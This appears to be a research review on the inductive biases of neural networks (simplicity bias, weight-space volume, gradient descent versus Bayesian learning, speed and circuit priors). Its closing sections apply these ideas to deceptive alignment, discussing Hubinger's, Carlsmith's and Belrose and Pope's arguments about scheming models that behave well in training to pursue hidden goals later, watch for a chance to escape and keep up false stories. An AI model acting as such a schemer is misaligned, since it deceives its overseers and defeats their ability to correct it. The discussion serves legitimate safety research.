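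A tanh network with small σ_w is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer and tend to get the same output. When σ_w is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow instead. Neighbouring inputs can then get unrelated outputs, so the truth table looks more like noise.

Mingard and colleagues made 10^8 draws at each setting and found that the bias weakened as σ_w rose from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the total probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, which matches the formula for a = 1. At σ_w = 8, nearly all the probability went to complex functions. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but the average probability is only 3 × 10^(−39), so each of these simple functions would appear about once in 30 trillion draws.

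They then trained both networks from 1,000 random starting points until the networks fitted all 64 training examples. On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 made many more errors on the other 64 inputs than the network with σ_w = 1. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, whereas the network with σ_w = 1 most often learned a simpler one. The gap between the two networks narrowed as the targets became more complex.

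Tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also generalised worse as σ_w or the number of layers increased.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation because the architecture and data stayed the same while the bias changed. Larger starting weights could also affect generalisation by changing how training proceeds, but there is evidence against this. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior by a term for how well functions of each complexity can fit the data, and the result closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found. How far trained networks follow the prior in general is a separate question.

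### A complexity measure taken from the network

Lempel-Ziv complexity has no particular connection to neural networks. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that is connected to them, the length of a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula joins inputs or their negations with AND to make clauses, then joins the clauses with OR. The whole formula may also be negated. Its length is the number of inputs that appear in it, counting repeats.

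For example, suppose a function outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Four rows of its truth table contain a 1, and writing one clause for each row takes 12 mentions of inputs. A shorter formula needs only six:

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃).

The DNF complexity of a function is the length of its shortest DNF formula, so here it is 6. For the parity of three inputs it is 12. Flipping any input changes the answer, so every clause has to include all three.

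The network in this study has two layers, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron computes one clause, and the output neuron applies the OR. Each non-zero first-layer weight corresponds to one mention of an input, so DNF complexity equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to compute the function. This number depends on formula length because the network has only two layers and no loops, whereas in Musat's looped networks the smallest number of non-zero weights depends on program length.

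A function's shortest program and its shortest DNF formula can have very different lengths. Parity has a short program for any number of inputs, but its shortest DNF formula for n inputs has length n × 2^(n−1), the highest possible for a function of n inputs. For seven inputs, this length is 448. DNF complexity can also differ from circuit size, because a deeper circuit can compute the parity of seven inputs with about 24 gates.

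*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the DNF work, discusses repeating patterns as another example. A table that repeats 0100 has a DNF complexity of 2 however long it is, because the output depends only on the last two inputs. A table that repeats 01001 can be generated by a program about as short as the one for 0100. But the pattern's length, five, is not a power of two, so the output depends on more than the last few inputs, and the shortest DNF formula grows with the table.

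Mingard drew 10^8 random settings of the discrete network with four inputs. These settings produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions, and functions with short formulas were generally far more common. Parity never appeared, although it has a short program. Its probability is about one in 46 billion per draw.

However, this network favours tables that are nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s much more than DNF complexity alone would suggest. With seven inputs, it needs 64 hidden neurons to guarantee that it can express every function. At that size, it copies its first input only if nearly every neuron's clause includes that input un-negated, which a random clause does with probability 1/3. The probability of the copying function is therefore about 3^(−64), or 3 × 10^(−31), even though its DNF formula has length 1. A function that outputs 1 for every input except one has a formula of length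 7, yet it turns up about once in several thousand draws.

Mingard also trained the discrete network on parity with a sampling method that approximates Bayesian learning. With seven inputs, the network eventually learned the parity of up to four of them, but it never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven. A penalty on non-zero weights helped with the simpler cases but not the hardest. For the parity of all seven inputs, more training examples made the predictions worse.

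The parity of four inputs, whose table is 0110 1001 1001 0110, is a smaller example of how this can happen. Suppose a learner always chooses the shortest formula that fits. After seeing the first four entries, it chooses the parity of two inputs, which repeats 0110 and gets 4 of the remaining 12 entries right. After seeing the first eight, it chooses the parity of three inputs and gets all of the remaining eight wrong. A learner that preferred short programs would have little reason to make this mistake, because programs for the parity of three and four inputs are about equally long.

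Ordinary two-layer networks with continuous weights learned parity over many inputs more easily than the discrete network did. The parity results therefore show that a network can favour short formulas over short programs, but they do not show that continuous networks do so as strongly.

### Networks with a weak bias or none

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues looked for the parts of an architecture that produce the bias. They gave networks random weights and evaluated them on a grid of inputs. They then measured the complexity of each resulting function by Lempel-Ziv compression, by how much of the function consists of rapid oscillations, and by how much consists of high-order polynomials. The three measures agreed closely.

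| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Keeps it low at any depth and any weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Raises it sharply as depth or weight size grows |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | Keep it low at any depth, for every activation tested |
| Multiplying signals together, as attention does | Raises it, even with ReLU |
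| Number of neurons per layer | None |

They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice. Transformers with random weights produced sequences of low complexity, but changing the architecture could alter that complexity too.

Teney trained a new activation function for each data set and found that ReLU's simplicity bias, which is near-optimal for classifying images, is too strong for some other tasks. When networks had to predict those image classes as numbers, irregular activation functions gave more complex solutions and better accuracy. Learned activation functions also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular data sets.

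An apparent bias can also arise because a network cannot express some functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) reports this problem in quantum neural networks, which are quantum circuits with adjustable settings. Networks that could not express every Boolean function could show an artificial bias, and any bias seemed to shrink in networks that could express them all. This concern applies less to the seven-bit experiments with ReLU and tanh, because those networks can express all or almost all of the functions.

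Ordinary networks are biased partly towards functions whose tables have unequal numbers of 0s and 1s. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that, in infinitely wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference. Entropy is highest when a table is half 0s and half 1s, so by this measure a table that alternates between 0 and 1 is highly complex, even though a tiny program can print it. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether entropy explained the whole bias by training networks on targets with exactly as many 0s as 1s. The networks still made more errors on targets with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity, so entropy explains only part of the bias.

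### Which prior do the measurements support?

If two seven-bit functions have equally long programs that take 100 and 100,000 steps, the Solomonoff prior gives them equal weight, and the speed prior penalises the slower one by only 10 more bits. That difference is easy to miss, because the Lempel-Ziv score for a 128-entry table moves in steps of 3.5 bits and its distance from the true K is unknown for most tables. Fitting a line to the results can hide the difference altogether if complex functions generally take longer to compute, because a larger value of a will absorb the penalty for time.

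Lempel-Ziv compression also gives a high complexity score to output with few repeated pieces, even when a short program can produce it, as with the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues have to assume that networks rarely compute functions with outputs like these. In support, they note that no function in their samples had both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score.

Seven-bit functions are too small to test this assumption properly. A program for the digits of π would probably be longer than the function's 128-bit output table, in which case printing the table directly would be shorter. Functions with more inputs could have short programs that run for a long time, but there are far too many of them to count by sampling, since even ten inputs allow 2^1,024 functions.

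The tables are also too small to show the main difference between programs and circuits. No seven-bit function needs more than about 400 gates, so the enormous penalty that a circuit prior places on long loops cannot show up. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability fell as the number of operations in a short logical formula for it rose, much as it fell with rising Lempel-Ziv complexity. We would expect the first trend under a circuit prior and the second under a program prior, but the two measures are correlated, so both trends are compatible with either prior.

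For images, the usual measure of a function's complexity is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Mingard and colleagues used it for the handwritten digits. It measures how finely the network divides up its inputs, which is only loosely related to program length and not directly related to running time.

Following Zipf's law is not enough to identify a network's prior. Mingard found this pattern in convolutional networks, transformers and networks for graph data, and proved that the Solomonoff prior approximately follows it too. But any prior will roughly follow it if about 2^C functions have complexity C and each has probability 2^(−C), whether complexity is measured by program length, gates or something else. Mingard gives an example of a prior that follows Zipf's law while ignoring the structure of the inputs. To identify a prior, we also need to know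 which functions occupy which ranks. On the same images, this order differed between fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

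## Does gradient descent follow the same bias as Bayesian learning?

Singular learning theory describes a probability distribution over all weight settings, whereas training follows a single path from a random start. In some experiments, gradient descent and Bayesian learning find almost the same functions with similar probabilities. In others, gradient descent generalises much better than random weights that fit the same examples. It can also miss short rules that Bayesian learning would find.

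### Volume and gradients

The usual argument for agreement is that simple functions fill more of weight space, so any search that does not work against them will probably end at one. Scherlis and Belrose make this precise in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). Let A and B be two regions of weight space that both fit the training data. The odds that training ends in A instead of B are

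(volume of A / volume of B) × (average density of training runs in A / the same for B),

where volume means the share of random starting weights that lie in a region. The volume hypothesis says that the first ratio usually outweighs the second. If A is 10^20 times larger than B, training ends in B more often only if it favours B's weights by more than 10^20.

A much stronger claim is that training draws weights from the Bayesian distribution itself. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this would be true if the noise from training on a few examples at a time had the right size and were equally strong everywhere and in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proposes choosing a constant learning rate that makes training approximate Bayesian learning.

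Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks, because the noise is stronger in steep directions and training would take unrealistically long to reach the Bayesian distribution. If the loss curves ten times more steeply in one direction than in another, the Bayesian distribution is about 3.2 times as wide in the flatter direction. Gradient descent without noise eventually produces a much larger difference, because it shrinks the spread of its starting points exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature. By the time the spread in the flatter direction has fallen by a factor of e, it is about 8,100 times as wide as the spread in the steeper one. Scherlis and Belrose find it more plausible that training matches the volumes of whole low-loss regions, but not the distribution inside each one.

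A separate argument is that training moves slowly near degenerate solutions and may get stuck there. Weights affect the loss only through the function they compute, so the gradient is zero in directions that don't change the function and small in directions that barely change it.

But gradient descent can move slowly near a degenerate solution without being drawn towards it. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, and its most degenerate solution is the origin, where they cross. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so a run that starts at (1, 0.5) ends at about (0.87, 0). It reaches the origin only if the two weights start with equal size. Bayesian learning, by contrast, puts more and more of its probability near the origin as data accumulate. Larger steps pull gradient descent towards the origin, but with a learning rate of 0.01, the first step from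 the same start shrinks the difference between the squares by only 0.01%. Training can also stall at a degenerate solution that fits the data badly, because the gradients there are small.

### Counting the functions that training finds

The most detailed comparison is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). Its main experiment trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The researchers identified each function by its labels on the test images, so there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions that fit the training set.

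They trained the network from a million random starts, stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian comparison, they sampled a million functions using a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each sample, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. The researchers also found strong correlations between the two sets of probabilities when they used other optimisers, convolutional and recurrent networks, and datasets of clothing photographs and film reviews.

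This is good evidence that the untrained network's bias largely carries over to training, at least for the most probable functions. But the test is less demanding than it seems from the 10^30 possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so 100 error rates, one for each image, nearly determine the probability of every function. Training and Bayesian sampling therefore mainly had to agree on which images are hard. The experiment also could not compare them on functions with many errors, because both methods find those too rarely to estimate their probabilities.

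Similar error rates alone would have been much weaker evidence, because methods with similar error rates can learn different functions. The researchers also tested the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, close to that of the other two methods, but it never found functions that accounted for about a third of the ordinary training runs.

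### Random search on small tasks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width formula by using "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. They found that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones, and concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. They also showed that bad solutions exist by training networks to fit 11 examples and misclassify five others.

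Later work traced much of the apparent equality to a poor choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) with a small convolutional architecture, 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and, for each method, 2,000 networks that fit those images.

| How the network was found | Average accuracy on new images |
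|---|---|
| Random weights that fit | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights between −1 and 1. These produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as every training image is on the right side of the decision boundary. The gradients then vanish, and training stops with the boundary still close to some images. Smaller starting weights let training continue and move the boundary away from them. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications.

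Random networks that fitted the training data still did far better than chance, so the architecture explains a large part of the generalisation. But gradient descent reduced the error rate from about 17% to 4%. When Peleg and Hein started it from random networks that already fitted the data, it improved almost all of them. This extra bias favours functions whose answers stay the same for some distance around each training image, which is not obviously a preference for short programs or for fast ones.

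Making the networks wider improved the ones trained by gradient descent but left random networks that fit the training data about the same. Adding layers made the random networks worse, and the trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein warn that depth may help when there is more data.

Their results do not contradict those of Mingard and colleagues, who used 10,000 training images instead of 16. Nobody can run guess and check on a training set that large, because even 16 balanced random labels take about 65,000 guesses on average, and each further label doubles that number. The evidence for close agreement on larger data sets therefore depends on the infinite-width approximation.

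Gradient descent and Bayesian learning can provably differ in one simple model. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that multiply several weight matrices together to reconstruct a table of numbers from too few measurements to determine it. Their experiments used 5 by 5 tables in which every row is a multiple of the same row, with 15 measurements for the 25 entries.

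For linear and tanh networks, they proved that guess and check does no better than ignoring the data once the network is wide enough. A very wide random network produces a table whose entries are nearly independent, so the measurements don't help predict the rest. In digit recognition, by contrast, a wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs. Gradient descent from small weights generalised well at every width in the linear and tanh experiments, and an earlier theorem guarantees this for two-layer linear networks under certain conditions.

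Extra layers had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a table whose rows are all multiples of one row, the kind of table the network had to find. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check then succeeds with probability approaching 1 as depth grows. Depth helps here because the target matches the bias that depth creates. It did not help Peleg and Hein's networks, perhaps because their targets did not match that bias.

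### Why random fitting networks behave like narrow ones

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) explains why guess and check generalises. It assumes that a narrow teacher network produces the correct labels and that a wider student network of the same depth has to learn them. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

For example, suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has one hidden layer of 10 neurons, the student has 1,000 hidden neurons, and Q = 16. The student copies the teacher if

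- ten of its hidden neurons have the teacher's input weights and biases, which fixes 10 × 101 = 1,010 values,
- the output neuron gives those ten the teacher's weights, ignores the other 990 and has the teacher's bias, which fixes 1,001 values.

The other 99,990 values can be anything, like the free bits of a short program. A random student therefore copies the teacher with probability at least p = 16^(−2,011), or 2^(−8,044).

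Guess and check would find such a copy after about 1/p guesses, so it effectively picks from a list of at most about 1/p functions, drawn before it sees the data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). If N is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε, probably no bad function on the list fits. Here, about 112,000 training examples are enough for an error below 5% with 95% probability. Counting all the student's weights in the same way would give about 5.7 million examples.

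The result depends on a narrow teacher existing. Buzaglo and colleagues apply their bound to ResNet18 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They calculate that for the bound to account for an error rate of 30%, a network with an eighth as many channels in each layer, and about 241,000 weights, would have to label the photographs correctly, but they cannot check whether such a network exists.

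*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the argument to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of the teacher then have zero volume, so the paper measures the volume of weights that almost copy it. This volume can be smaller for deep teachers because small errors in the weights may grow from layer to layer. The general bound on the number of examples therefore gains a factor of the teacher's depth, though the factor is smaller for deep teachers that resist such errors. This factor limits what the proof can guarantee, but does not show that random networks penalise depth that much. The paper also shows that random networks that fit the training data can generalise when a few of the labels are wrong.

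Both papers leave out gradient descent altogether, so they explain the bias that the architecture provides but not how closely training follows it.

### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check is impossible for large networks, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a network that has already been trained. They move away from its weights in many random directions and record the distance r at which its output probabilities have changed by a set amount, usually an average of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). In a network with n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, which they adjust so that each setting of the weights counts in proportion to its probability at the start of training.

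The power n makes this difficult because, with a million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about 10^4,321 times as much. A random sample almost certainly misses the directions that contribute most, so the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct the estimate for this. They find these directions using the record of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam keeps during training.

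For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that random starting weights would behave like the trained model is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits for each of its roughly 31 million weights. The true probability is likely higher, because the estimation method still tends to underestimate volume.

To compare good and bad generalisation, they trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. One was also trained to do badly on a separate "poison" set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones. It also had a smaller estimated volume, even when they measured it using only ordinary training images, on which both networks behaved alike. Its volume fell below the other network's after about 30,000 training steps, when the losses on ordinary new images and on the poison set also diverged strongly.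 Before that, the poisoned network had the larger volume because it had learned less.

These results are consistent with the volume hypothesis, but the method measures the volume around one solution, not the total volume of all solutions that generalise equally well. Solutions that generalise poorly could each have a small volume around them and still fill more of weight space in total because there are more of them. This would reconcile the results with Peleg and Hein's finding that the functions gradient descent tends to learn occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

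The estimates also don't show the degeneracy that λ measures. As Scherlis and Belrose reduced the allowed change in outputs, the volume shrank about as fast as it would in a regular model, where λ is half the number of weights. They suspect this is because they measured changes in the outputs rather than in the training loss, or because they weighted the volume by the starting distribution.

### A transition that training misses

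*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares gradient descent with Bayesian learning in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct the original six. It assigns each of the six inputs an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

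| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The free energy formula predicts that Bayesian learning switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In samples from the Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700.

They then ran gradient descent with 1,000 examples. It moved through a series of four-sided solutions, then to the pentagon, and then to the pentagon with the extra bias. The loss fell at each transition and the estimated λ rose, so training went from simple solutions to more complex ones, as Bayesian learning does when it gets more data. But the researchers never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon. The pentagon with the extra bias has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so neither quantity explains why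 training would stay there.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the move to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at each step. Gradient descent has to travel through the weights between the two solutions, whereas a Bayesian transition needs no path between them. They therefore propose that each transition in training has a matching Bayesian transition, but not the reverse. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

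### Parity

Parity is a much more extreme case. Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the correct answer is 1 when an odd number of nine particular bits are 1. There are about 1.9 × 10^12 ways to choose the nine bits, so a program needs only about 41 bits to specify them, plus a short routine to count how many are 1.

A Bayesian learner that assigns equal prior probability to all these rules needs very few examples. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules, so after 50 examples probably only the correct one is left.

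Bayesian learning over network weights can also succeed. Nine ReLU neurons can compute this parity with whole-number weights between −8 and 7, so the example with 1,000 hidden neurons covers it as a teacher, and about 112,000 training examples are enough for an error below 5%. Success depends on the architecture, though. The network that computes logical formulas failed on six-bit and seven-bit parities even with approximately Bayesian learning.

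Gradient descent has trouble because it relies on partial progress. Knowing any eight of the nine relevant bits gives no information about the answer, so a partly correct rule predicts no better than chance.

At the start of training, the part of a weight's gradient that depends on the labels is each example's label times the weight's effect on the output, averaged over the examples. Different parity rules are uncorrelated, so the squares of this effect's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. There are 1.9 × 10^12 rules with nine bits, so the average squared correlation over them is at most 1 in 1.9 × 10^12. Random variation between examples hides a correlation this small unless there are around 10^12 examples. With fewer, a large network can still fit the training set by memorising it, without finding the rule.

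Gradient descent needs about as many examples as there are possible rules, so at the start it does little better than trying the rules one by one. But parity rules obey linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0, so Gaussian elimination can solve for 100 unknown bits in about a million steps, using slightly more than 100 examples.

### Search time and running time

Parity shows that training penalises functions that take a long time to find. The speed prior's penalty depends instead on how long the finished program takes to run. Comparing parity with a majority vote over the same nine bits distinguishes the two penalties.

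| | Majority of nine bits | Parity of nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to name the inputs | 41 | 41 |
| Work for the finished program | Count the 1s, check whether there are more than four | Count the 1s, check whether the count is odd |
| Correlation of each relevant bit with the answer | 0.27 | 0 |
| Examples before the signal stands out | About 100 | About 10^12 |

The Solomonoff prior and the speed prior both give these two rules nearly equal weight, because the programs that compute them have almost the same length and running time. Gradient descent learns majority easily because each relevant bit helps predict the output on its own.

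Search time can also fall when running time does not. Suppose the training data include, after each input bit, the parity of the bits so far. Each new parity then depends on at most two bits, the previous parity and the current input, and gradient descent can learn such small steps. The learned program does at least as much work as before, but training can now find it.

The penalty on search time therefore depends on the optimiser, the architecture, the training data and how long the developers are willing to train. A function's weight under a speed prior, by contrast, is fixed once the machine has been chosen.

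In some search methods, programs that take longer to run also take longer to find. For example, the phased procedure behind Schmidhuber's speed prior finishes running a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps after a total of about 2^ℓ × t steps, so doubling t doubles the search time. Gradient descent does not test programs in this way, but running time can still affect its search, for instance when it trains a loop with many passes. If training fails to learn a slow function, the function may have a small share of weight space, as it would under a speed prior, or it may have a large share that gradient descent cannot reach.

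## What would the answer change in arguments about deceptive AI models?

Inductive bias matters to AI safety partly because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Such a model might have a shorter description than an honest one but need more computation. A penalty on computation would then favor the honest model, but the size of the penalty matters as much as whether there is one. On the best-known estimates, a speed prior would hardly change the odds between the two models, whereas a circuit prior could make the honest one more likely.

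### A short goal and extra reasoning

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He compares models that all understand what their developers want and all behave perfectly in training, but for different reasons:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
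- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well so that training does not get in the way of it.

Hubinger divides each model into a world model, a planning procedure, and a goal. Any capable model needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so the models' descriptions differ in length mainly because of their goals. If the developers want something complicated, an internally aligned model has to encode all of it. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to the right source of instructions, though the pointer has to distinguish, for example, what a person wants from what a computer has stored. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including one that takes very little to describe, such as collecting gold coins.

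The deceptive model also has to work out what the developers want and why it should comply. Hubinger argues that it can do this while running, so its weights don't have to store the conclusions. On this view, deception makes a model slower but not more complex.

This comparison assumes that training ends at the same kind of solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger has a separate argument for the case where the route matters. Early in training, a model may pick up goals that only partly match what the developers want. Gradient descent could improve its behaviour quickly by making those goals long-term, because a model that understands training would then behave well to protect them. That argument depends on which changes improve performance fastest, so neither the Solomonoff prior nor the speed prior would settle it.

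### Hubinger's doubts about the speed prior

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger considers whether a speed prior could prevent deception. An honest model only has to work out how to do its task, while a deceptive one also has to work out that doing the task serves its goal. He uses "speed prior" for a family of priors, including those that penalise the size or depth of circuits.

He doubts that the time an honest model saves would make up for its longer description. A prior that penalised only time would favour a lookup table that memorises the training examples. A usable speed prior therefore has to penalise length too, and it may then favour the deceptive model, whose goal is shorter to describe.

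The argument is also weaker if a model can store in memory the conclusion that it should behave well, because looking it up later may take very little time.

A speed prior might also lead to deception if the model itself searches for algorithms to solve its task. It could select a model that searches quickly, and the quickest search usually finds algorithms that are short and easy to specify rather than fast to run. Hubinger thinks these short algorithms are likely to be deceptive.

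A strong penalty on computation could also make models less useful. In Hubinger's example, a model learns to predict how balls bounce in a box. If the balls mostly hit their neighbours during training, a speed prior favours a model that checks only for collisions between neighbours, which fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem.

Hubinger doubts that a speed prior could solve the problem of deception by itself, but thinks that a stronger bias towards speed would probably make models safer, though they might also perform worse. He finds circuit size promising because it combines length and computation in one number, so nobody has to choose a balance between them. But he knows of no reason why that balance would favour honest models.

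### Carlsmith's estimates

Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of both effects in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls deceptive models schemers and measures simplicity mainly by how many parameters a model uses.

He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a complicated concept such as honesty. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the model. But a schemer also needs to understand honesty in order to imitate it, so it needs those parameters too. It can save parameters only on the pointer that makes a concept the model's goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer takes at most about 50 bits on average. At one bit per parameter, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters.

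To estimate the extra reasoning, Carlsmith imagines a feedforward network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If a schemer needs ten steps to work out that it should behave well, it uses about 0.1% of its computation on this. He compares this with the more generous estimate of the saving in parameters, 0.0001%, and guesses that the extra reasoning matters more.

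His comparison assumes that a given share of computation matters about as much as the same share of parameters. The priors in this debate give the two very different relative weights. The table applies these priors to a schemer that saves 50 bits on its goal and runs 0.1% longer. For the circuit prior, the calculation assumes that each of the ten extra steps needs 1,000 new gates, at the earlier rate of about 20 bits per gate.

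| Prior | Saving on the goal | Penalty for extra reasoning | Favoured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | 50 bits | 0 | Schemer, by 2^50 to 1 |
| Speed prior | 50 bits | 0.0014 bits | Schemer, by almost 2^50 to 1 |
| Circuit prior | 50 bits | 200,000 bits | Non-schemer, by an enormous factor |

Under the speed prior, the schemer would have to run about 2^50 times longer for the penalty to cancel its 50-bit advantage. Under the circuit prior, the penalty would exceed that advantage even if each extra step needed only one gate, since ten gates take about 200 bits.

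The circuit figure depends on whether the extra steps need new weights. Hubinger assumes that honest and deceptive models share a general planning procedure. If the deceptive model can use that procedure to work out that good behaviour serves its hidden goal, it may need no extra gates. A model that reasons by chain of thought also doesn't need extra weights to reason for longer.

Carlsmith points out other disadvantages of scheming. A schemer has to keep checking whether it can safely stop behaving well, and it may have to keep a false story consistent while people try to expose it. It can instead store the decision to behave well, but this takes up parameters, and training might then preserve the stored decision and remove the goal that led to it.

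Carlsmith also notes an odd implication of the simplicity argument. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, it could produce a model with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen had nothing to do with its training. He is sceptical of this.

His best guess is that the penalty for extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. But he thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices, such as when developers stop training.

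### Belrose and Pope's objection

In the counting version of the argument, many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would make it honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that fits the 992 gets most of the others wrong. Networks nevertheless generalise, so counting the functions that fit is a bad way to predict which one training will produce.

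Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model has a separate component for its goal. They think that training produces many habits suited to particular situations, and that a goal is a summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, we can learn little about the weights by comparing the description lengths of different goals.

In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at about 0.1% or less.

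Neither bias settles the arguments about deceptive models. Chain of thought lets a model with limited depth reason in many steps, and an honest model, like a deceptive one, has to react sharply to small changes in its input, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

Hubinger replied that his argument counts programs or weight settings, not functions. A commenter illustrated the difference with a network that can represent any one-megabyte (8-million-bit) file. A lookup table of the training data that takes up half the file leaves 4 million bits free. A general rule that needs 10,000 bits leaves 7,990,000 free, so far more files implement it. Counting files therefore predicts that the network will generalise. The same count applied to goals favours whichever goal takes the fewest bits to specify.

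This answers the comparison with addition only if weight settings behave enough like programs. Belrose wrote that she "would be shocked" if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger said he had used programs only to expose a mistake in the reasoning, and that he would prefer a prior closer to real networks, such as the one for infinitely wide networks. He acknowledged that it is hard to connect such a prior with deception. Belrose said she had not seen anyone make a counting argument based on one.

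In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter who doubted the counting argument said they had assumed networks were closer to a speed prior than to the Solomonoff prior. Another replied that deception does take more computation, but that this might be only infinitesimal evidence against it. The speed-prior penalty in Carlsmith's example is similarly small, at 0.0014 bits.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, concluding that counts of possible goals provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. It makes the comparison with a random line drawn across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we choose the line. A count of possible goals likewise depends on how training selects them.

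### The pull of reward

Researchers have recently begun to apply singular learning theory to this question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The model's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how far that policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's.

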